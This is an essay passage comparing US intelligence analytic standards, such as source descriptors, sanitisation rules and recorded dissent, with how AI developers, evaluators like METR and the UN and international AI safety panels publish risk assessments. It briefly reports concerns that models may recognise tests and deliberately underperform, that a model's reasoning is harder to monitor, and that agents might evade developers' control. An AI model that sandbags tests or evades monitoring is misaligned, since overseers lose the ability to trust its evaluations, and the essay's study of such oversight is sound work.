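> A non-profit evaluator tested the model for three weeks before its release in May. It used a version without safeguards but could not see the training data. The developer provided free access and paid no fee. The developer could delete confidential details from the evaluator's report, and deleted two passages, but could not change the conclusions. The evaluator wants access to future models. The developer updated the model in July.

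**An anonymous employee in the press**

> The source is a current employee of an AI developer whom a newspaper quoted anonymously in October. The employee read the internal test results but did not run the tests, and the newspaper has not seen the results. The employee opposed the model's release. The results date from June, before the developer retrained the model. A second newspaper has reported the same claim, possibly from the same person.

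**A government statement based on undisclosed intelligence**

> In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI stated that Chinese companies had copied American AI models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies can collect secret intelligence, but they give no evidence alongside this judgment. Their government competes with China in AI. The dates they give for one company's copying are inconsistent. The agencies describe activity since late 2024, but the statement does not show when they learned of it.

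Each descriptor applies to a particular claim. The system card for Opus 5.5 would need a different one for its finding on AI research, because Anthropic cites outside testing for that finding. The employee's descriptor would also change if the claim were about office morale, which any member of staff can observe directly.

### A source summary statement for a chapter

A descriptor covers one source at a time, so it may not reveal that ten sources share an origin. ODNI therefore strongly encourages analysts to add a source summary statement, which assesses the sources together. It should cover their strengths and weaknesses, which sources matter most to the key judgments, where sources confirm or contradict one another, and any special expertise behind the assessment. *Show Your Work*, by Pangea Research, gives the example of a report with 15 sources in which one supports the key judgment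 and 14 are peripheral.

A statement for a chapter on how much AI is speeding up AI research might read:

> This chapter relies mainly on Anthropic's records and METR's measurements. METR's October 2026 study of Anthropic matters most to our key judgment. METR reached its own conclusions, but it used Anthropic's data, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence before publication. Anthropic also supplied the figures for the code that Claude writes and the research it leads, so we do not treat them as confirmation. Three other organisations' estimates of how fast the length of software tasks is growing use METR's data, so we count them and METR's own estimate as one source. One writer reports data from inside OpenAI and Google that suggests slower growth. We have no internal records from Chinese developers. Two of us have run machine-learning experiments, but none of us has worked for a developer.

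A reader could learn from this statement that the chapter has far fewer independent sources than its endnotes suggest. The statement also lists the evidence that would most improve the chapter, such as records from a second developer.

### How AI reports mark developers' sources

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a prominent scientific assessment of AI, uses a much shorter signal, an asterisk beside "industry-affiliated references" in the text and the reference list. The asterisk means that a for-profit AI company published the work or that more than half of its authors are affiliated with such a company.

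The marking is not fully consistent. The reference list has no asterisk beside a 2022 paper in which OpenAI researchers trained models to follow instructions using human feedback, although the next entry, a similar paper from Anthropic, has one. The paper on AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structure of biological molecules, has no asterisk either. The compilers may have treated these two papers differently because they appeared in a journal or conference proceedings, but the rule makes no exception for such publications. An unmarked reference is therefore not necessarily independent of industry.

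The asterisk also covers only affiliation. Bengio and colleagues correctly leave it off METR's 2025 paper on long tasks because METR is a non-profit, but readers cannot tell from a missing asterisk how far an evaluator relied on a developer for access. A paper with 40% company authors gets no asterisk, and the asterisk does not distinguish a company's admissions from its boasts.

The report does disclose other industry involvement. It lists 18 industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and states that the independent writers had full discretion over the content.

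### What evaluators disclose

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe the models risk losing access or facing legal threats. An evaluator therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with a developer even without a financial tie.

METR's disclosures about OpenAI's approval of its post and about Anthropic's redactions help readers judge what may be missing. An evaluator's assurance that such a review did not change its conclusions also helps, but the evaluator's own motives may influence that assurance too.

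*IBIB* (2026), a comparison of AI systems for businesses, includes an unusually detailed disclosure. All the authors work for Iterate.ai, which sells such systems, and some of the eleven systems they ranked belong to competitors. Iterate.ai paid for the study, including $245.99 to run the models. No supplier gave the authors free or early access, and none saw the results before publication or had a right of reply. This kept the suppliers from influencing the ranking, but it also gave them no chance to point out mistakes. Letting suppliers comment on the results but not block publication would give them that chance while keeping the ranking independent.

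*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators and developers agree in advance on access, information handling, independence and legal protection. If they published the main terms, anyone citing the evaluation could use them to write its source descriptor. The proposal also warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine the evaluator's independence, so the terms should cover notes and records as well as the final report.

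An evaluator also needs a way to report that it saw too little evidence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends allowing "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a developer cannot pass by withholding information. In a descriptor, this finding would mean something very different from "the evaluator found no problem".

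### Length, exposure and false reassurance

The *International AI Safety Report* has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to a think tank's summary, BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A 70-word descriptor for each reference would add about 100,000 words, or some 200 pages at 500 words a page. The writers could instead describe only the sources that their main conclusions depend on. If there were 100 of these, the descriptors would fill about 14 pages, and a summary statement for each chapter would add a few more.

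Being identified is more dangerous for employees than for companies. A developer can look up which staff opened a test report, so describing a source as someone who "read the internal test results" may narrow the search to a few dozen people, and "opposed the model's release" may narrow it to one. A journalist or assessor should consider what the employer already knows before choosing the details. Leaving out the source's motive protects the employee but makes the claim harder to weigh. An assessor who has to omit it can at least state that the descriptor is incomplete.

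A detailed descriptor may also reassure readers more than it should. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* points out that money is the easiest conflict of interest to disclose, while political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify. Disclosure also doesn't let readers check a result. Iterate.ai's researchers disclosed their funding but kept their test material private, and they acknowledged that readers cannot disprove results based on it.

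Descriptors can also turn into boilerplate. If the descriptor for every system card includes the sentence "the developer has a commercial interest", readers will soon skip it, and the sentence will be misleading when the company reports something that harms its interests. For OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, the descriptor should state that the company had no obvious reason to invent the finding.

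## Publishing key judgments when the evidence stays secret

ODNI requires agencies to remove endnotes and source descriptors from public reports, which leaves mostly the key judgments. ODNI's *Iran* (2007), the public part of an estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, is a full example. Treverton's *CIA Support to Policymakers* (2013), a case study for the CIA, reports that the secret version had 140 pages and 1,500 source notes.

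The public text opens with a scope note, which lists the questions, the main assumptions and the date of the latest information. A note on terms follows, then eight lettered judgments, most with a confidence level, a likelihood or both. Dissents appear beside the judgments they concern. For example, most agencies thought Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb between 2010 and 2015. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought this unlikely before 2013, citing technical problems. A final table compares the judgments with those of 2005.

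The note on terms also covers phrases that Directive 203's list leaves out. The agencies used "might" and "may" when they could not assess a likelihood, and "we cannot rule out" for an unlikely event that was serious enough to mention. OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra. In the agencies' usage, that would have meant OpenAI thought the rating unlikely, but it gave Astra that rating within a month.

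### The rule in Directive 208

Agencies sanitise a report by removing secret details so that more people can read it. ODNI's Directive 208, *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products*, requires the sanitised version's "facts, judgments, confidence levels, and probabilistic language" to be consistent with those in the secret version. If analysts wrote "probably" and "low confidence" in the secret version, the public version must include both.

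ODNI does not mention dissents in this rule, though a dissent is presumably a judgment. It also does not require agencies to publish every judgment, so a version that accurately gives three of eight might comply. Only someone who has both versions can check whether the published one complies.

### The October 2002 paper on Iraq

On 4 October 2002, days after the agencies finished their secret estimate on Iraq, the CIA published a white paper on the same subject. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two texts in its 2004 report. The table shows some of the differences, as described in the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*.

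| Subject | Secret estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical stockpile | "Although we have little specific information", probably at least 100 tons and possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Chemical production | "We assess that" Iraq has resumed it | Iraq has resumed it |
| Unmanned aircraft | Probably for delivering biological agents; Air Force intelligence disagrees | No disagreement recorded |
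| Delivery of biological agents | Bombs, missiles, sprayers and covert operatives | The same, "including potentially against the U.S. homeland" |

Officials told the committee's staff that they had removed "we assess" and "we judge" for purely stylistic reasons, because the paper would represent the whole government. But where the agencies had assessed in the secret text that Iraq had resumed making four named agents, the public text presented resumed production as fact and applied "probably" only to which agents Iraq was making.

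Officials began drafting the white paper before senators asked for the estimate, and later merged it with declassified parts of the estimate. Prados (2008), in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, published a draft from July 2002, two months before the senators' request. He found that the changes after July only strengthened the charges against Iraq and closely followed comments from the Pentagon's policy office. He concludes that the CIA rewrote the paper to suit the administration. The texts show the direction of the changes, but the motive is his inference. After a year of investigation, the committee's staff still could not explain how the main differences arose.

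In October 2002, a reader without a security clearance could not have discovered any of this. The paper used "probably" often enough to look careful, but it did not show that the Air Force, the agency with the main responsibility for analysing unmanned aircraft, disagreed about them.

Directive 208 would have forbidden most of these changes. It would have allowed the unqualified statement that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons", because the public text copied that mistake word for word from the secret one.

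### A definition in a footnote

In the first key judgment of the 2007 estimate, the agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had "halted its nuclear weapons program" in autumn 2003. A footnote defined the programme as work on designing and building a weapon, together with secret work to convert and enrich uranium. The definition excluded Iran's declared civil enrichment.

That exclusion mattered because the United Nations had imposed sanctions over the declared enrichment. Treverton points out that Iran's speed in reaching a bomb depended on accumulating enriched uranium, since weapon design was well-understood engineering. The agencies did not make this clear in the key judgments, and many readers took the first sentence to mean that the danger had passed. Iran's president called the estimate a "great victory", and President Bush wrote that support for new sanctions faded. Critics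 at the Heritage Foundation complained that the agencies had buried an extremely narrow definition in a footnote.

At their meeting on 27 November 2007, the agency heads decided to keep the judgments secret, and they assumed that their readers would know the subject. They put the halt first because it was the largest change since 2005, in keeping with Directive 203's rule on explaining changes. Bush decided that weekend to publish the judgments, and ODNI released the text on 3 December.

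Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, recalled that he could not rewrite the key judgments for publication because Congress would have compared the public and secret versions and accused the White House of manipulation, as it had over Iraq. He also said that the judgments would have been "very different" if the agencies had written them to be published. Treverton therefore advises drafters to assume that key judgments will become public, but warns against softening bad news as a result.

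Moving a definition into the main text is safer than softening the judgment, because the facts, likelihood and confidence level stay the same. The agencies could have opened with, "In autumn 2003, Iran stopped work on designing a nuclear weapon, but it is still enriching uranium, the step that takes longest." Directive 208 would allow this.

A reader in 2007 could check more than a reader of the Iraq paper could:

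- **The change since 2005.** The agencies had then held with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. They now thought it less determined than they had been judging. A high-confidence judgment had lasted about two and a half years.
- **Consistency.** The footnote counted secret enrichment as part of the programme that had halted, but in a later judgment the agencies wrote only that this enrichment had "probably" stopped.
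- **The civil programme.** International inspectors published reports on the enrichment that the footnote excluded.

Readers of the public text could not check the new intelligence from 2007 that had changed the agencies' view. They were also not told that the secret version had an annex on other explanations for that intelligence, or that analysts had tested whether Iran might have planted it. Senior intelligence officials repeated the main findings until early 2012, but they were speaking for the agencies that had made them.

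### A split over the origin of COVID-19

In August 2021, US intelligence agencies published their judgments on the pandemic's origin in ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council judged, with low confidence, that the first infection most likely came from an animal. One agency judged, with moderate confidence, that it most likely came from a laboratory-associated incident. Analysts at three others could not agree on either explanation.

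The four-to-one count is weak evidence for a natural origin because the agencies did not reach their judgments from independent evidence. They had examined the same material, and ODNI attributed most of the split to how they weighed secret reports, scientific papers and the gaps in both. ODNI did not name the agencies, so readers could not check whether the one with moderate confidence had special expertise. ProPublica reports that a later document named the FBI and the Department of Energy as the two agencies then favouring a laboratory incident, but did not name the four favouring a natural origin.

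In October 2021, ODNI published a longer version, *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, which explained why confidence was low. In a two-day exercise using Heuer's matrix, analysts found that most reports fitted both hypotheses, and they judged that the rest were not credible. Readers could follow this reasoning but had to trust the judgment about credibility, because the few reports that might have settled the question stayed secret.

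As with Iran, a definition affected the result. If a scientist caught the virus while collecting samples from bats in a cave, the agencies would count it as a laboratory-associated incident. A reader who took the term to mean only a leak from a building in Wuhan would misread the judgment. This time, however, the definition was in the main text.

The agencies also published what evidence might change their assessments, such as samples from the earliest patients or proof that a Wuhan laboratory had handled the virus. Readers could later check whether such evidence had emerged. In January 2025, the CIA announced that it leaned towards a research-related origin. Fortune (2025) reported that the change did not rest on new intelligence. The agency must therefore have weighed the old evidence differently, but its short public statement did not explain how.

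### Raw reports without a judgment

On 16 July 2026, President Trump announced in a televised speech that he was declassifying documents about threats to American elections. The White House posted 56 files. In the most quoted file, an undated note, the CIA described a Chinese policy in mid-2018 of trying to reduce Trump's votes or prevent his re-election.

In *The Receipts Behind the Address*, Phillips, a commentator who supports the release, checked the president's quotation against the note and found it accurate. That confirms what the CIA wrote, but judging whether China had such a policy requires knowing who told the CIA and how that person knew, and the note omits both. An international affairs professor writes in Columbia Gorge News that a declassified record may be one source's claim or a draft, not a conclusion that analysts reached after weighing the evidence.

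The Steady State, a group critical of the release, says in *Documents Released in Conjunction with President Trump's Speech* (2026) that the note also lacks an author, an office, a serial number and any sign of agency review. The group thinks the note is probably a cherry-picked compilation of genuine reports, made at the White House's direction. It concedes that a hasty but innocent compilation would fit the same evidence.

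Readers could compare the files with one finished assessment. In 2021, the agencies found no sign that any foreign actor had tried to alter the technical side of the 2020 vote. They also found that China had been collecting information on American voters since at least 2008, probably to predict results, according to Khaleej Times' *'Shocking vulnerabilities': Trump accuses China of 2020 election interference* (2026). So the files on Chinese voter data described a known activity, and they did not show that China had changed any votes. Before the speech, some White House officials had feared that the release could mislead. Directive 208 does not guard against misleading releases because, like Directive 203, it covers only analysis.

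### AI assessments that withhold evidence

The agencies' March 2026 threat assessment gives AI its own section, but the table of contents lists neither a note on terms nor separate key judgments. The AI section starts on page 12 and runs about a page, followed by quantum computing on page 13. In the foreword, the agencies write that both technologies are "expected to have a significant impact on national security". They attach no confidence level to this judgment, and it is hard to think of an event that would prove it wrong.

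Omissions are even harder to interpret. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that the assessment covers AI in combat and economic competition but leaves out disinformation. The agencies may think the threat from disinformation has shrunk, may disagree about it, or may have preferred not to publish their view.

Public hearings could fill some of these gaps. Brian O'Neill, a retired CIA executive, recalls in The Contrarian article *When Intelligence Stops Judging, It Stops Mattering* that the agency's director told senators in March that collection on China had doubled. Nobody asked how many of the sources were untested or how much confidence analysts had in them.

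AI developers' risk assessments also give a short conclusion based on records that outsiders cannot see. When Anthropic changed its assessment of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", readers could tell that the estimate had risen but not by how much, because neither term is on Directive 203's list of probability terms.

An outside reviewer who has read the unredacted evidence can tell readers whether the public conclusions match it, which conclusions rest on the removed passages, and whether those passages contain contrary evidence. The Senate committee made such a comparison for Iraq, but it appeared 21 months after the white paper, long after the war had begun. An outside reviewer can report much sooner.

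METR's October 2026 study of Anthropic partly met this standard. METR identified the conclusions that rested on redacted material, and it partly addressed contrary evidence by warning that much of this material was ambiguous. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, as they did in 2007, when two participants in the Iran estimate explained that unspecified "intelligence gaps" had lowered their confidence.

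### A template for one judgment

The example below is based on what METR and Anthropic have published. The probability, the definition and the dissent are invented, although the probability is consistent with METR's best estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI twice as fast as a year earlier.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Judgment | Anthropic is probably (55–80%) making at least 18 months of progress a year, measured at its pace of October 2025. "Progress" means higher scores on a fixed set of tests, not more code. |
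| Confidence | We have low confidence in this judgment, because nearly all the evidence comes from one company's records. |
| Dissent | One of our six members puts the chance at about even, because the tests favour tidy tasks over real research. |
| Change | This is our first judgment on the question. |
| Withheld | Anthropic chose which evidence to remove. METR saw the removed evidence and has identified where its conclusions depend on it. |
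| What would change it | Records from a second developer could raise our confidence. If Anthropic's scores rise more slowly over the next six months, we will lower the probability. |

The definition is in the first row because readers missed the one in the Iran footnote. The dissent includes its reason, so a reader who thinks the tests are sound can discount the dissent. The "withheld" row, which has no equivalent in the intelligence documents, lists who removed the evidence and who has seen it. Neither fact would expose a secret.

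A press release that shortens the judgment should include the first two rows in full. "Anthropic's AI progress has sped up by half" would omit the likelihood, the definition and the confidence level, much as the white paper did.

### Trusting whoever chose what to publish

Even if every published key judgment is perfect, readers still depend on whoever selected them. Suppose an agency holds 20 judgments on AI, ten alarming and ten reassuring, and publishes five. If it chose at random, all five would be alarming only about 1.6% of the time, so a reader who knew about all 20 would suspect a deliberate choice. Without that knowledge, the reader would think AI more dangerous than the agency does, even though each judgment was accurate and consistent with the secret text.

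The best remedy is to publish the questions before anyone knows the answers. Agencies already settle an estimate's questions in its terms of reference before they start drafting. If they published those questions, readers could see which ones went unanswered. An AI developer could likewise commit to the same ten questions for every model and print "withheld" beside any it would not answer.

It also helps if the interested party doesn't decide whether to publish. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that Congress had called for an unclassified summary of the Iran judgments, though officials presented the release as their own choice. The annual threat assessment exists because a law requires it. But an agency can meet such a requirement without being specific, as the foreword's sentence on AI shows.

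When an outside reviewer checks the evidence, readers have to trust the reviewer instead of the developer, and a developer that picks its own reviewer may pick a lenient one. Two reviewers with different interests, such as a rival government's institute and a non-profit, would be harder to influence, but the developer might show each of them less than it would show one.

As with AI developers, readers can judge an agency by its record if its judgments are specific enough to turn out wrong. In 2007, the agencies gave late 2009 as the earliest date by which Iran could make enough uranium for a bomb, and thought that date very unlikely. Readers could check that judgment by waiting, but waiting would not help them check a judgment as vague as AI having "a significant impact". A minister who must decide this month whether to restrict a model cannot wait for a record, and has only the published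 judgment and the word of whoever has read the unpublished material.

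## Where secret estimates and public scientific assessments of AI differ

A public body that assesses AI could adopt the intelligence agencies' standards as they stand. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. People who assess AI face the same kind of evidence as intelligence analysts.
2. The intelligence standards handle such evidence well.
3. The standards would also work in a public body with members from many countries.

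Nobody appears to have published this whole argument, or a reply to it. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries, compares the UN's new AI panel with the international panels on climate and biodiversity in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He argues that such bodies must balance political legitimacy against scientific credibility. Griffin, writing about American estimates, sees the same tension "wherever scientific objectivity has to be reconciled with political legitimacy". Neither asks whether one kind of body could use the other's rules.

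Intelligence agencies have long borrowed from science. Griffin describes how Sherman Kent brought the rigour of social science to the CIA. Intelligence Community Directive 205, *Analytic Outreach* (2013), tells agencies to consult outside experts and cite what they learn from them, though only experts with a clearance may see secret material. Because analytic standards came partly from universities, universities should find them easier to adopt than rules written to protect secrets.

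### How much of the evidence is secret

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) supports the first premise for the most advanced models. According to the panel, companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The panel also warns that models may recognise tests and deliberately underperform.

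AI testers increasingly keep their test questions private, much as intelligence agencies protect their sources. A published question soon stops providing useful information, because a developer can train a model on it and the model can memorise the answer.

But much of the panel's evidence is ordinary published research. The panel lists seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs, and whether governance rules work. Most of these gaps exist because the effects are new or hard to measure, not because somebody is hiding the answer.

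The panel cites two studies of AI's effect on jobs that reached different results. One found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others. The other, a Danish study, found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions, but it could also come from the studies' data and methods. An intelligence officer might grade both studies B2, which would not help a reader choose between these explanations. To do that, researchers would have to apply one method to both countries.

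The first premise therefore holds for developers' private tests and state programmes, but not for most of what a general assessment of AI covers.

There is little evidence for the second premise, since researchers have not shown that reports meeting Directive 203 are more often right. Some of the directive's rules have better support than others. For example, readers understand probability terms better when the numerical range appears beside them, and public assessments can present the ranges this way too.

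### Two public bodies

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI safety summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. A panel drawn from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations advises him, according to the UK government page *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. The latest full edition appeared in February 2026.

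The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The panel must publish a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, but may not recommend policies or cover military uses. The Secretary-General proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July. Its next annual report is due for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* page.

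| | US estimate | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissions it | Senior officials or members of Congress | Governments, after the Bletchley summit | The UN General Assembly |
| Who may see the evidence | Readers with the right clearance | Anyone, except for what developers keep private | Anyone, except for what developers keep private |
| Who can repeat the work | Agencies with the same access | Researchers with the same data and models | Researchers with the same data and models |
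| Who signs | The heads of the agencies | The chair and named writers | The 40 members |
| How it records dissent | Beside the judgment, usually naming the agency | The text should explain where and why experts disagree | Members agree broadly but need not endorse every point |
| What governments may change | Agencies write it, and policymakers should not edit it | They advise, but the writers decide | Nothing |
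| Whether anyone scores the judgments | Inquiries examine some failures | No published scores | No published scores |

The two public reports are not independent of each other. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. The UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report for two of its central points: that assurance about safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, and that governments must act before the evidence is complete. The reports' agreement on these points is therefore not independent confirmation.

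Governments have far more control over the climate and biodiversity panels than over the AI panel. Oweke explains that governments help choose those panels' questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. In negotiations on the AI panel, developing countries wanted governments to have some say over its administration and a larger role in nominating experts, but richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. As a result, the AI panel is more like an American estimate than the climate panel is, in that officials can ask the question but should not edit the answer. The drawback is that governments can more easily disown a text they never approved.

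### Protecting sources from the countries under assessment

An American intelligence agency can report what an agent inside a Chinese laboratory said without revealing the information to China. The UN panel has two Chinese and two American members, and its report went to all 193 member states, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). An engineer who wanted to tell the panel about a secret project would have to trust 40 people from 37 countries, possibly including the engineer's own. Even if they all kept the secret, the panel could not publish enough detail for other scientists to check the account.

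The ban on military subjects makes this less of a problem, because many of the most heavily guarded programmes fall outside the panel's remit. It also means that if the report does not mention a country's military AI programme, readers cannot infer from that whether one exists.

Some of the standards for handling secret evidence, such as the rules on sanitising a report for wider release, are therefore of little use to the panel. Source descriptors are still useful, since a published paper can also have an author with a stake in its conclusions.

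### Members with interests of their own

Before American analysts see secret material, investigators look into matters such as their finances and foreign contacts. Members of the UN panel must instead declare potential conflicts of interest, and they promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.

Oweke counts four panel members whose main job is at a large American technology company. Their knowledge of how such companies train and test models is useful, but they are also assessing an industry that employs them. The panel's preliminary report lists members by name and country but not by employer. A source summary statement would disclose these jobs.

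The influence of four people depends on how the panel decides what to include. Ressa told reporters that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus, but its disclaimer gives no number for "broad". If a finding needs the support of 37 of the 40 members, four could block it. If it needs 30, they would need seven others to join them. According to Oweke, the General Assembly could not agree on detailed rules and left the panel's procedures undefined.

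Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's report leaves open how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. The panel does disclose its donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. An American intelligence estimate is funded only by the government whose policy it informs, so neither is free of its funders' interests.

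Including scientists from rival countries, such as the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel, can also make the panel's findings stronger. A conclusion they all accept is less likely to serve any one government's interest than one written by a single country's agencies. But this works only if the members are free to disagree, and a scientist who lives under a government that punishes critics may find it hard to keep a promise of independence.

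The panel also relies more on peer review of the work than on vetting of the person behind it. Reviewers can catch a faulty calculation that a background check would miss, but they usually trust the data they are given, so they would probably not have exposed Curveball. The equivalent risk for AI is that a developer reports a test result that is internally consistent but wrong.

Peer review also takes time. The panel wrote its preliminary report in about three months, which is how long American officers say they would ideally have for an estimate. It plans to consult outside experts more widely, mostly after the report. The climate panel's cycle lasts six to seven years, which allows extensive review but would be far too slow for AI.

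### Consensus or recorded dissent

A rule that admits only findings with broad support can keep out errors. In 2002, Air Force intelligence disagreed with the claim that Iraq's unmanned aircraft were probably intended to deliver biological agents. Under a strict consensus rule, that claim might never have reached the estimate.

The same rule hides the extent of disagreement. Suppose 24 members of a panel think AI agents will soon be able to evade their developers' control, and 16 do not. If the panel leaves the subject out, readers cannot tell whether its members disagreed or were not interested. The public summary on the origin of COVID-19 was more informative because it gave the number of agencies on each side. The UN panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreements, so it could publish such counts. Leaving out names would protect members who face pressure at home.

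The panel could also state how likely its warnings are to come true. It writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". In the 2007 estimate on Iran, the agencies used "may" for events whose likelihood they could not assess. If the panel uses the word the same way, it should tell readers.

### Replication and open correction

Anyone can check a public assessment. Outside statisticians have reanalysed METR's time horizons without asking permission, whereas in 2002 nobody outside the agencies could have checked Curveball's account. The International Atomic Energy Agency, also an outside body, exposed the forged documents about uranium from Niger in March 2003, while CIA reports based on them were still in circulation.

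Public reference lists also let readers correct smaller errors. In the preliminary report, two references on language software for African healthcare give different authors and titles but the same web address, so at least one must be wrong. The International AI Safety Report appears under two numbers, so a reader counting references would count it twice. Neither error changes a main finding. Only readers with a clearance could have found these errors in a secret estimate.

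Replication is also limited in AI because outsiders lack access to many of the models and test questions. A partial remedy is to give the private questions to a second laboratory, which can rerun the test without publishing them. That laboratory then needs secrecy rules much like an intelligence agency's.

Public judgments are also easier to score if they are specific enough. Researchers who study American estimates often wait decades for declassification, but anyone can compare the UN panel's July 2026 report with what has happened by May 2027. The panel reports that "one study" found the length of certain software tasks doubling every four to seven months, and that if this continues, AI agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. Nobody can mark that forecast right or wrong because it gives no date, success rate or type of task.

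### The Super Intelligence Force

In the United States, one official is now in charge of both the intelligence standards and a national assessment of AI. On 4 October 2026, President Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

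It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027.

Clayton could give the Force secret intelligence on foreign AI, which public panels lack. As Director, he oversees the agencies that collect it, and the 2004 Act makes him responsible for the integrity of their analysis. He could require the Force to separate evidence from assumption, state likelihoods and record dissent. But Directive 203 covers the agencies' own analysis, so it probably does not bind a White House task force.

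The Force also has a policy goal, which an estimate should not have. Trump tasked it with ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to his announcement, which AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) prints in full. In a television interview in September, Clayton had already rejected calls for a pause in AI development. He told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The Force would probably recommend moving fast whatever the evidence showed, so readers would learn little from that recommendation and much more from one to slow down.

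On 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and told the administration to propose a federal definition. Until there is one, nobody can test a claim that America leads in super intelligence.

### The future of the National Intelligence Council

The National Intelligence Council, the body best placed to write an American estimate on AI, is losing staff. About 20 people had left by July 2026, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. The administration had also put the Council's top official on leave. Reuters' *U.S. intelligence employees brace for cuts under new director* reports that two CIA officers who served on the Council lost their jobs in the previous year's cuts.

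ODNI expanded the Council's duties in 2025 by moving the work of three centres into the Council and a neighbouring directorate, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Says ODNI Should Act as ‘Board of Directors’ Over Intel Community*. The centres dealt with foreign influence, biological and other weapons, and cyber threats. An estimate on AI would need expertise in at least cyber threats, biological threats and China.

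The losses also weaken a link between secret analysis and public science. Directive 205 puts the Council's chairman in charge of the agencies' programmes for consulting outside experts. An estimate on AI would depend on such consultation more than most estimates do, because many of the people who understand the models best work at universities and companies.

Opinions differ on whether the Council will recover. Gregory Treverton, who once chaired it, defended its staff in June, writing that he had known the politics of only his closest colleagues there. Senator Tom Cotton has said he long favoured shrinking or abolishing ODNI. If ODNI were abolished, Congress would have to move the Council or let it close, because federal law places it inside ODNI. *Trump’s new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil* (Lillis, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) reports that current and former officials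 said Clayton would most likely oversee ODNI's slide into obsolescence.

Clayton told senators in July that ODNI should act like a board of directors, coordinating the agencies and settling their disputes without running operations. That role could suit the Council, whose estimates are meant to combine the agencies' views, but it would leave much of the analysis to agencies that need not cooperate. Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026), citing NBC News, reports that in November he began asking some former staff to return. He started with people on loan from other agencies, who make up much of ODNI's workforce.
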